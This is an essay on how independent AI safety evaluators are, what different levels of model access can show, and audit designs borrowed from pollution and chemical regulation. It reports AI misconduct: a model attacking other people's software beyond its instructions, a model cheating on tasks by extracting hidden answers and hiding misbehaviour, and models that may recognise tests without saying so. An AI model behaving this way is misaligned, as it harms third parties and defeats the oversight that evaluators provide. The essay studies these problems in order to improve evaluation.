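Proving that an institute softened its findings for a developer would require something like a harsher draft and evidence of why the institute changed it. A worse result from another tester of the same model would also raise suspicion. Outsiders rarely have such evidence for a model before its release. An institute could be lenient for years without anyone noticing, so a lack of known cases would be only weak evidence of its impartiality.

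The best evidence that AISI's assessments are not mild is a letter its directors wrote to the British prime minister on 29 November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained highly uncertain. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office published the letter on 30 November.

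This was a blunt statement from an institute that relies on developers' goodwill. But the passages that Burnham and the newspaper quoted concern the industry as a whole, and a general warning harms a company less than a bad report on its latest product. Some developers had expressed similar worries. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments to "pace the frontier", so the letter did not contradict every company AISI depends on.

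The letter also suited Burnham, who wanted a G20 agreement on AI and cited the letter before a parliamentary committee, so its quick publication does not show that a British government would release a finding it disliked. A harder test of AISI's independence would be a public report that criticised a partner's new model by name when both the company and ministers would have preferred that AISI say nothing.

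## What AI evaluators can conclude from the access they are given

AISI has criticised a partner's new model by name at least once. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes what OpenAI's model did when researchers asked it only to complete a hacking test. In 29.2% of the simulations, the model went beyond its instructions and attacked other people's software, for example by creating fake identities and adding malicious code to open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). There is no sign that OpenAI or ministers opposed publication, so this was not the hardest test of AISI's independence.

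AISI could measure this because OpenAI let it test the model before release with the cyber classifiers turned off. These are separate programs that block dangerous activity. With them on, AISI could not easily have distinguished what the model would attempt from what they would block.

### Six levels of access

| Access | What testers can check | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public model | How the product responds to ordinary and hostile users | What the model could do without its filters |
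| A version with safeguards reduced | Dangerous abilities | That the version matches the one on sale, and which safeguards remain |
| The model's written reasoning | Cheating, and signs that the model recognises a test | That training has not taught the model to hide its intentions |
| The weights | The effects of retraining, and activity inside the model | What data the model learned from |
| Training information | Whether the model had already seen the test questions | That the records are complete |
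| Internal logs and staff | Accidents, monitoring and use inside the company | That the company has not held back logs or steered staff |

A tester with access only to the public model can show that a safeguard fails by getting past it. A refusal is much weaker evidence about what the model can do.

Removing safeguards helps evaluators measure a model's abilities, but removing one layer can leave others in place. When the US centre CAISI compared American and Chinese models for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it tested the American models' abilities with system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, disabled, but did not remove the tendency to refuse that developers train into the model itself. A poor score could therefore still partly reflect refusals.

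Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this text from customers. It can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for OpenAI and others, found that GPT-5.6 Sol expressed this suspicion in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cautions against taking the lower rate as good news. The newer model may recognise tests less often, or it may recognise them without writing it down, and evaluators cannot tell which from the written reasoning alone.

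Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Testers who have them can run the model on their own computers, so they know that no outside filter is changing its answers. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, or study its internal activity for signs of deception. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need this kind of access because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release.

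Even a model's weights don't list its training data, which may have included a public test's questions. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI had the weights but relied on its own private software test, whose questions could not have leaked into the training data. GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on that test. A private test can therefore partly replace training records, although outsiders cannot check whether the test is fair.

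Access to logs and staff matters most for harm that occurs before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been preparing to work inside companies, but the Hugging Face example supports the argument.

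In one such exercise, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and an employee of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR. Questioning the public model would not have revealed these weaknesses.

### What 100 failures can show

If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts to break into a simulated network, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below about 3%. A model with a true success rate of p would fail every attempt with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 2.95%.

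An attack that succeeds less than 3% of the time can still be dangerous. If the true rate is 1%, a tester has a 37% chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts, but an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Software can repeat an attack with far less effort than a person can.

The 3% limit also applies only to that version of the model when run with the tester's prompts and tools and the time or computing power allowed for each attempt. Small changes in method can affect the result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommended, so the developer's expertise affected the measurement even though CAISI had its own copy of the model.

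Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability, and more attempts cannot make up for doing it poorly. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, there is a 30% chance that the tester's method cannot bring the ability out at all, and otherwise each attempt has a 20% chance of success. After ten failures, the tester should think there is a 27% chance that the model has the ability. After 100 failures the chance is 23%, and after 1,000 it is still 23%. To learn more, the tester needs a different method, just as a toxicologist needs a different test when the standard one cannot detect a particular harm.

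In 2024, AISI acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its methods had "a long way to go" before they came close to the most a determined user could get from a model. It also judged the science of evaluation too young to certify any model as safe. AISI's quick automated tests took a few days, its standard tests one to two weeks and its most thorough tests several weeks. A developer that allows only a week of testing before launch effectively rules out the most thorough tests.

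AISI's later results show how quickly a reassuring finding can go out of date. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With its cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in the same way, succeeded in every completed run. A government that had concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that OpenAI's models in general could not break into such a network would soon have been wrong.

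Success is much stronger evidence than failure, because a single genuine success proves that the ability exists. In the tests reported in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model broke in on all 12 attempts, which puts its success rate in that setting above about 78% with 95% confidence. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company therefore cannot tell from this result how likely the public version is to break into the company's own, defended network.

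A test can also be too easy to show the upper limit of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and concluded that the tasks could not establish that limit. METR judged the model to be broadly in line with the existing trend, partly because Anthropic had supplied a little additional evidence that supported this.

### A well-equipped evaluation that could not measure the model

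In September 2026, after leading AI companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* discussed how to make the results useful. To produce evidence, an evaluator needs both access and a measurement that shows what it appears to show. Three months earlier, METR had found such a measurement hard to get from GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model on OpenAI's computers (METR, 2026). METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a setup guide, answers to a questionnaire, scores from other tests and reports of incidents inside the company. METR did not say how many days its access lasted.

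METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
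|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, citing the long-term trend and the test scores from OpenAI. That conclusion may well be right, but it depended partly on the company's figures because METR's own tests were largely inconclusive on this central question.

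METR also found some reassurance in the incident reports. OpenAI had noticed its model cheating and hiding misbehaviour, and had told METR about it. This suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. A company that wanted only to look good would have had a reason to keep these incidents quiet. However, METR could not know how many incidents OpenAI had missed or left out. It also warned that future models might seem to behave better only because they had learned to evade detection, and said that testers could not rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

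### What Anthropic supplied to METR

METR had the same length of access to two Anthropic models in September 2026 but relied on a different balance of evidence for each. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it had API access with visible reasoning for ten business days and ran a small number of tests. Its primary evidence included information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also drew on its knowledge of earlier models.

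For Claude Opus 5.5, METR again had ten business days and used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not assess whether the model had good or bad intentions, and did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own safety policy.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Opus 5.5, says that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That is a fair use of outside work, provided readers don't take "consistent with" to mean "verified". When an evaluator has relied on a company's own scores, its agreement with the company is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sets of tests. The eight authorities that agreed on glyphosate were in a similar position,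 because they had read largely the same company studies.

METR also treats such short evaluations as limited. In observations dated 23 September, it judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one coding task and on what Anthropic had told it. When METR published the observations in November, it referred readers for its broader view to a newer assessment of Anthropic that drew on much more internal information.

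### Who approves the text

OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the two sides had an informal understanding that the review would look only for confidential material, and that the review did not change the report's conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI would have had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

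METR drafted its summaries of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could review and edit them, and METR approved the final text. METR could refuse to approve a misleading edit, but a reader who sees only the final version cannot tell what Anthropic changed.

A company that can block reports can disclose selectively, which makes the reports that do appear less valuable, even if the company never uses this power. METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI did not use it on the GPT-5.6 Sol report, but readers cannot take that account as reassurance about evaluators who disclose less.

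In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. They called for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. METR's notes on its agreements meet much of the disclosure condition. Full editorial control is harder to reconcile with a company's right to edit or block what evaluators publish.

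Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's longer independence standard cannot stop an evaluator from writing a favourable report in the hope of being invited back. His example, an invented company run by two dolls, illustrates the incentive but does not show that any evaluator has acted on it. Evaluators do have reason to stay on good terms with companies, though. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluators without existing ties to a company had limited access to models.

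### The security case for limiting access

Developers have serious reasons not to give evaluators full access. A thief who obtained a model's weights could remove its safeguards and run it where nobody could monitor or withdraw it. A version with its safeguards disabled would be immediately useful to criminals, and training details could help a competitor.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident. The incidents are still a reasonable argument against sending weights to every small organisation that wants to test them. METR also thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets.

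These reasons justify some limits better than others. A developer worried about theft could let testers use the weights on its own secure computers, or let them read logs without taking copies away. Security concerns do not justify giving testers ten days instead of thirty, or letting a company block a conclusion that reveals no secret. When a developer cites security for such a restriction, officials have reason to ask what leak it would prevent.

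### Testing models without the developer's consent

Open-weight models are a useful comparison because anyone can download them. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup worked. Its stated sources were its own tests and results Z.ai had already published.

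The resulting report plainly described GLM-5.2's weaknesses. The model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack. It also answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models did. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into an attack, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available markers, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

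AISI used the same freedom to estimate that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also ran each model about ten times on a simulated company network, where an attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The four-month figure comes from the short tasks. On the network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

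Neither institute tested the open models as deeply as the weights allowed, even though neither needed the developers' consent. CAISI warned that users could remove a model's trained refusals, but did not examine any version without them. AISI did not tune its methods to get the best from the open models, and said that it had probably slightly understated their abilities. Developers' restrictions therefore cannot be the only reason evaluations fall short, since staff, time and computing power also limit them.

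Even with open weights, the comparison still depended partly on developers. CAISI needed versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled, and the public cannot get these versions. An American developer could have removed its model from this part of the comparison by withdrawing from its agreement.

Developers' consent may have mattered more for publishing evaluations than for running them. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, a month after officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations. On 23 July NIST posted *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of another Chinese model. The halt evidently had exceptions, and both reports covered foreign developers, whose cooperation the centre did not need and whose models the administration had political reasons to portray as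 inferior or unsafe.

CAISI sorts models by country in its charts and stresses in its summary that GLM-5.2 "lags behind the U.S. frontier". However, it also calls GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and finds it potentially more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open models. AISI, which answers to a different government, likewise placed GLM-5.2's performance on short hacking tasks alongside Claude Opus 4.6. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. These comparisons make it unlikely that CAISI invented the lag for political reasons. They are less reassuring about its findings on safeguards, because CAISI keeps its own hacking and biology questions secret.

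The developer's consent still matters until the weights are public. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks, an outside tester who wanted the weights would have had to ask Z.ai, as AISI has to ask OpenAI.

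## Changing who commissions and pays for the evidence

A company that chooses and pays its own tester can reward a lenient one with more work. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit, and for almost two decades each factory hired its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study, conducted with the state's pollution regulator, of what happens when factories can no longer choose their auditors.

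### The experiment in Gujarat

The existing system had strict rules. Audit teams had to hold technical degrees and renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it risked losing its certification if it filed a false report. But an audit often cost less than taking the measurements it required, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

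The experiment covered all 473 factories eligible for these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. Most made textiles. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Factories in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

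Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories in the old system, which the auditors there did not expect. The auditors had reported that particle levels in chimney smoke were within the legal limit at 93% of these factories, including 73% in a narrow band just below the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

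In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more truthfully when somebody other than the factory chose and paid them. The result therefore cannot be explained by more honest auditors joining the new system. These firms were still selling audits to factories in the ordinary way, so the hope of later work from industry did not stop them from reporting more truthfully. An AI evaluator with only a handful of possible clients may have more to lose by displeasing one of them.

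About six months after the last audits, a survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the factories under the new system. J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom punished small violations severely, but it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Factories seem to have changed their behaviour in response to honest reports mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

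The emissions result is less robust than the result on false reporting. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argued against capping because the factories with those readings had long records of violations and other samples from the same sites were also very dirty.

### Why the parts of the package are hard to separate

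The researchers introduced random assignment, fixed pay and rechecks together. Testing every combination of these three measures and the accuracy bonus would have split the factories into 16 groups of about 30, too few per group for reliable estimates.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody rechecks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the numbers. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some rechecking. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

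The bonus began a year later, which gives a partial clue to its effect. When the bonus started, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trend and to the other factories. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so another change at the same time may have contributed to the rise. The threat of rechecks was also substantial. If each factory had an independent one-in-five chance of a recheck, an auditor who invented readings for ten factories would have escaped detection only about 11% of the time.

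Gujarat later adopted some of the package. The regulator approved the changes in 2012, but the court that had created the audit scheme did not agree until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. However, 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were still only reading the audit reports, not sending anyone to recheck the measurements. 3ie had helped fund the experiment, so it had no obvious reason to understate the experiment's influence. The experiment supports the full package, but nobody has shown that the version Gujarat adopted works as well.

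### Tests that need rare skills

Two teams with the same equipment should get roughly the same reading from the same outlet at a factory. Safety studies and AI evaluations are harder to recheck because competent testers can disagree in good faith. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it scored cheating. A bonus for agreeing with a second tester might only encourage testers to use the same flawed method.

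A recheck can repeat only part of the test. For an animal study, a second laboratory could remeasure a random sample of the stored brain slides. For an AI evaluation, another team could rerun some of the tasks on the same version of the model and read the transcripts. This would catch invented or careless results at a fraction of the cost of a full repeat, but it would not reveal that the original laboratory had chosen an insensitive rat strain.

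Random assignment is also harder when there are few qualified testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far more than the number of organisations that can test an advanced AI model thoroughly. Even with only two testers, a random draw would stop a developer from choosing the more lenient one, but it might pick a team that did not know that type of model well. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to get to know a client, but longer assignments would also give testers more time to form close ties with the company's staff.

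Separating a tester's pay from its findings transfers most easily, because it does not depend on what the tester measures. Other arrangements separate the two to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who gets the results | What the company still controls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, by lottery | Central pool | Regulator and factory | How it runs the factory on the day of a scheduled audit | Randomised experiment |
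| Study commissioned by an agency | Agency | Company, through a fee | Agency | The sample and the timing of its application | Mostly a proposal |
| Government laboratory | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Government | Access to an unreleased product | Long use, few direct comparisons |
| Health Effects Institute | The institute | Government and vehicle makers | The institute, which publishes them | Whether to keep contributing | Long use and a well-known reanalysis |
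| AI clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Depends on its rules | Whether to join, and access to the model | Untested |
| Licensed private verifier | Usually the developer | Developer | Developer, and officials under some bills | Choice of verifier and often the scope | Untested for advanced AI |
| Liability insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer | What it tells the insurer | Untested for advanced AI |

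### Studies commissioned by an agency

Mie and Rudén want European authorities, rather than pesticide companies, to commission future safety studies. The authorities would know about every study from the start, and the companies could no longer influence how a study was designed or interpreted, or whether anyone saw the results. The companies could still pay for the studies through a fee.

If the agency commissioned the tests, it could prevent a gap like the nine missing brain-development studies, but only for new work. The company would also keep some influence, because it would supply the chemical, decide when to apply, and be able to run small trials of its own first. The laboratory would earn most of its income from manufacturers, so it might still hope for later contracts from them. The agency could reduce this problem by withholding the manufacturer's name from the laboratory and having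 another laboratory recheck some measurements.

Cost and delay are more serious objections. Brain-development studies are expensive and use many animals, and Mie and Rudén cite an estimate that only about 165 chemicals had undergone one by 2020. An agency would need enough toxicologists to design the studies and supervise the contracts, or a backlog could form. Officials who did not bear the cost might also order more tests than they needed, whereas a company that pays for its own studies is tempted to order too few.

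The European Union already has a limited version of this arrangement. Since 2021, the European Commission has been able to ask EFSA to commission publicly funded studies to verify disputed evidence, but only in exceptional circumstances. These studies supplement the company's dossier, and companies remain responsible for most of the evidence.

### Government laboratories

A government can also run the tests itself. The US National Toxicology Program has tested chemicals at public expense since 1978. Public testing takes the choice of study design away from the manufacturer, but it does not end scientific disputes. In a large study of bisphenol A, a US Food and Drug Administration laboratory raised and dosed the rats and gave their tissue to university scientists. The agency concluded in 2018 that low doses had minimal effects, but several of the university scientists thought the project showed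 harm.

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares who carries out audits in nine regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts, to inform AI auditing. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and a few large companies dominated the industry. The paper recommends that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could review company procedures and test models from the outside.

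The risk of leaks is a good reason for this division. A government tester can hold a security clearance, and using one public laboratory means fewer copies of sensitive material than using many private firms. But the paper estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for the work. Its comparison of industries describes how they organise their audits but does not measure which arrangements work best.

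A government laboratory would still have to get unreleased models from developers, and politicians could stop it from publishing, as American officials did in June 2026. A levy on all developers could give the laboratory a steadier budget without making it depend on any one of them, but would not protect it from interference by its own government.

### The Health Effects Institute and the Six Cities study

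In 1980 the EPA and motor vehicle manufacturers set up the Health Effects Institute, a US non-profit that studies the effects of air pollution. Each side provides about half of its core funding. The institute chooses the researchers, and a separate committee reviews their work before publication. A vehicle maker can threaten to stop contributing, but it cannot pick a sympathetic scientist or block the publication of an unwelcome study.

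The best-known test of this arrangement involved a study of 8,111 adults in six American cities. Harvard researchers followed them for 14 to 16 years and reported in 1993 that, after allowing for smoking and other differences, death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

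Harvard agreed to let the institute arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which checked samples of the records, repeated the original calculation, and found a difference of 28% instead of 26%. The team then tried other statistical models and added variables that the Harvard researchers had left out. The link between pollution and deaths generally remained, though it was stronger among people with less education.

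The institute published the work in July 2000. Car makers had helped pay for a report that strengthened the case for a rule many industry groups had fought, which is good evidence that the institute's funding did not determine its conclusion. Each side also had some reason to accept the result, because neither had chosen the analysts.

The case is less informative about product testing because the disputed data came from a university and industry was the sceptic, the reverse of the usual position in a pesticide assessment. A reanalysis also cannot correct every weakness in a study's design. Krewski's team could test the calculations thoroughly but still had only six cities to compare. The work took about three years, and an AI developer might release several generations of models in that time.

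A similar institute for AI could still be useful for examining incidents and other disputed evidence. Developers might let an outside team examine confidential logs if rivals could not see them. However, the institute would need developers to provide those logs, whereas scientists can measure polluted air without a car maker's permission.

### A clearinghouse for AI auditors

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a system for AI similar to the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in and decide which auditor examined which company. Developers would still pay for the audits but could no longer choose the auditor they expected to be most lenient.

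Evaluating AI can be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. METR used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. A clearinghouse could have paid for this access from a common fund. Public money would not go far at its present level, since $400,000 is 4% of the annual budget of the US government's AI testing centre.

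Making the fee optional is a weakness because a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out. In Gujarat, a factory could lose its electricity for failing to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted none in a given year. Some had closed or said they were exempt, but the pollution data suggest that some of those that did not report under the old system were especially dirty. A compulsory fee and audit would make it harder for the riskiest companies to avoid scrutiny, but would probably be harder to get through Congress.

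The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more vulnerable to partisan influence, and partly for this reason it wants private firms to do the auditing. But the clearinghouse would operate under federal oversight, so an administration that controlled its leadership could influence which auditors it accredited or how it assigned them. Assigning auditors randomly under published rules would leave officials less room to do this than deciding case by case.

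The Gujarat results are encouraging for the proposal, but the experiment tested more than accreditation and neutral assignment. Gujarat's auditors had government certification under the old system too, and still filed false reports. A clearinghouse would also need to recheck some evaluations and remove auditors who did poor work.

### Private verifiers chosen by the developer

Most American proposals let developers choose their auditors. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by the non-profit Fathom, describes the usual model, which Fathom promotes. The government sets safety goals and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to check whether AI systems meet those goals. Supporters think private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their methods faster than a legislature can change the law.

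The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The verifiers would audit how the companies manage risk and report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed the plan. A developer might support such a law because it wants better safety, or because it would rather choose its own verifier than face a stricter regulator.

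Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from a verifier would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. This gives developers a reason to take part, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

California's scheme is voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the state must certify verifiers by January 2028. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says verifiers must use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a second bill at the same time, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own independence standards.

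Rules on independence can keep a verifier from auditing controls it helped design or owning shares in its client, but the verifier will still want to be hired again. In Gujarat, competition between certified auditors drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly. AI Frontiers makes the same objection to licensed verifiers, since developers would typically select and pay them.

Audits might be more reliable in a small market than they were in Gujarat, because a well-known verifier would have a reputation to protect and could lose every client at once in a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets may give auditors better incentives, and they found some evidence that accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge more. But they also point out that the few large credit rating agencies in the United States did not remain reliable without strong oversight.

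The White House accord with AI companies in September 2026 is vaguer than the state laws. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it calls for outside auditors or evaluators without saying who qualifies or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore meet the commitment with a narrow review that left out its greatest risks. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her objection is sound, because readers can learn little from a favourable report unless they know what the auditor was allowed to examine.

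### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has made audits compulsory, so a developer with a dangerous product will not be able to avoid one by declining to volunteer, as it could under California's scheme. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

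Requiring annual audits does not by itself make the auditors independent. Gujarat's factories also had to submit audits every year, and the reports were often false because the factories hired the auditors and almost nobody checked their work. If AI developers choose and pay their auditors under the Illinois law, officials will need another way to check whether the audits are honest, such as repeating a sample of the tests.

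The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accountants, as supporters often do. American companies choose their accountants too. After several accounting scandals, Congress created an oversight body in 2002 that inspects audit firms and can fine them. Three former heads of the federal securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. Financial auditing is therefore a precedent for supervising the auditors that companies hire, not for preventing companies from choosing them.

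Accountants also have long-established rules about what to count. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to design AI evaluations that measure what they are supposed to. An Illinois auditor may find it easier to establish whether a company followed its own safety plan than whether the plan is good enough. Annual audits may also miss models that a company develops and releases between visits, unless the auditor looks at how the company makes development and release decisions.

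### Liability insurance instead of verifiers

The AI Frontiers essay, also published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers hired by developers. An insurer that underestimates a risk may have to pay for an accident, whereas a verifier that makes the same mistake may lose only its reputation. The insurer would therefore have a financial reason to examine the developer carefully and charge more for unsafe practices. Motor insurers have a similar interest in accurate crash data, and they fund the institute that compared Waymo's cars with human drivers.

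Insurers can also have better reasons to invest in safety than their customers do. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner has no financial reason to count the neighbours' benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Because there are so few leading AI developers, one insurer might cover several of them and gain from safety research that they could all use.

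The argument for insurance depends on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California advisory group that insurance would probably not make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless victims could also hold them liable. An insurer has little reason to prevent damage that its customer would not have to pay for.

Limits on coverage create a similar problem. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing an accident that does $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer expects to lose only $5 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to the public but only $2.5 million to the insurer, so the insurer would gain little by insisting on a measure that cost $10 million. The gap is greatest for the worst accidents, which are the main reason for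 assessing these models.

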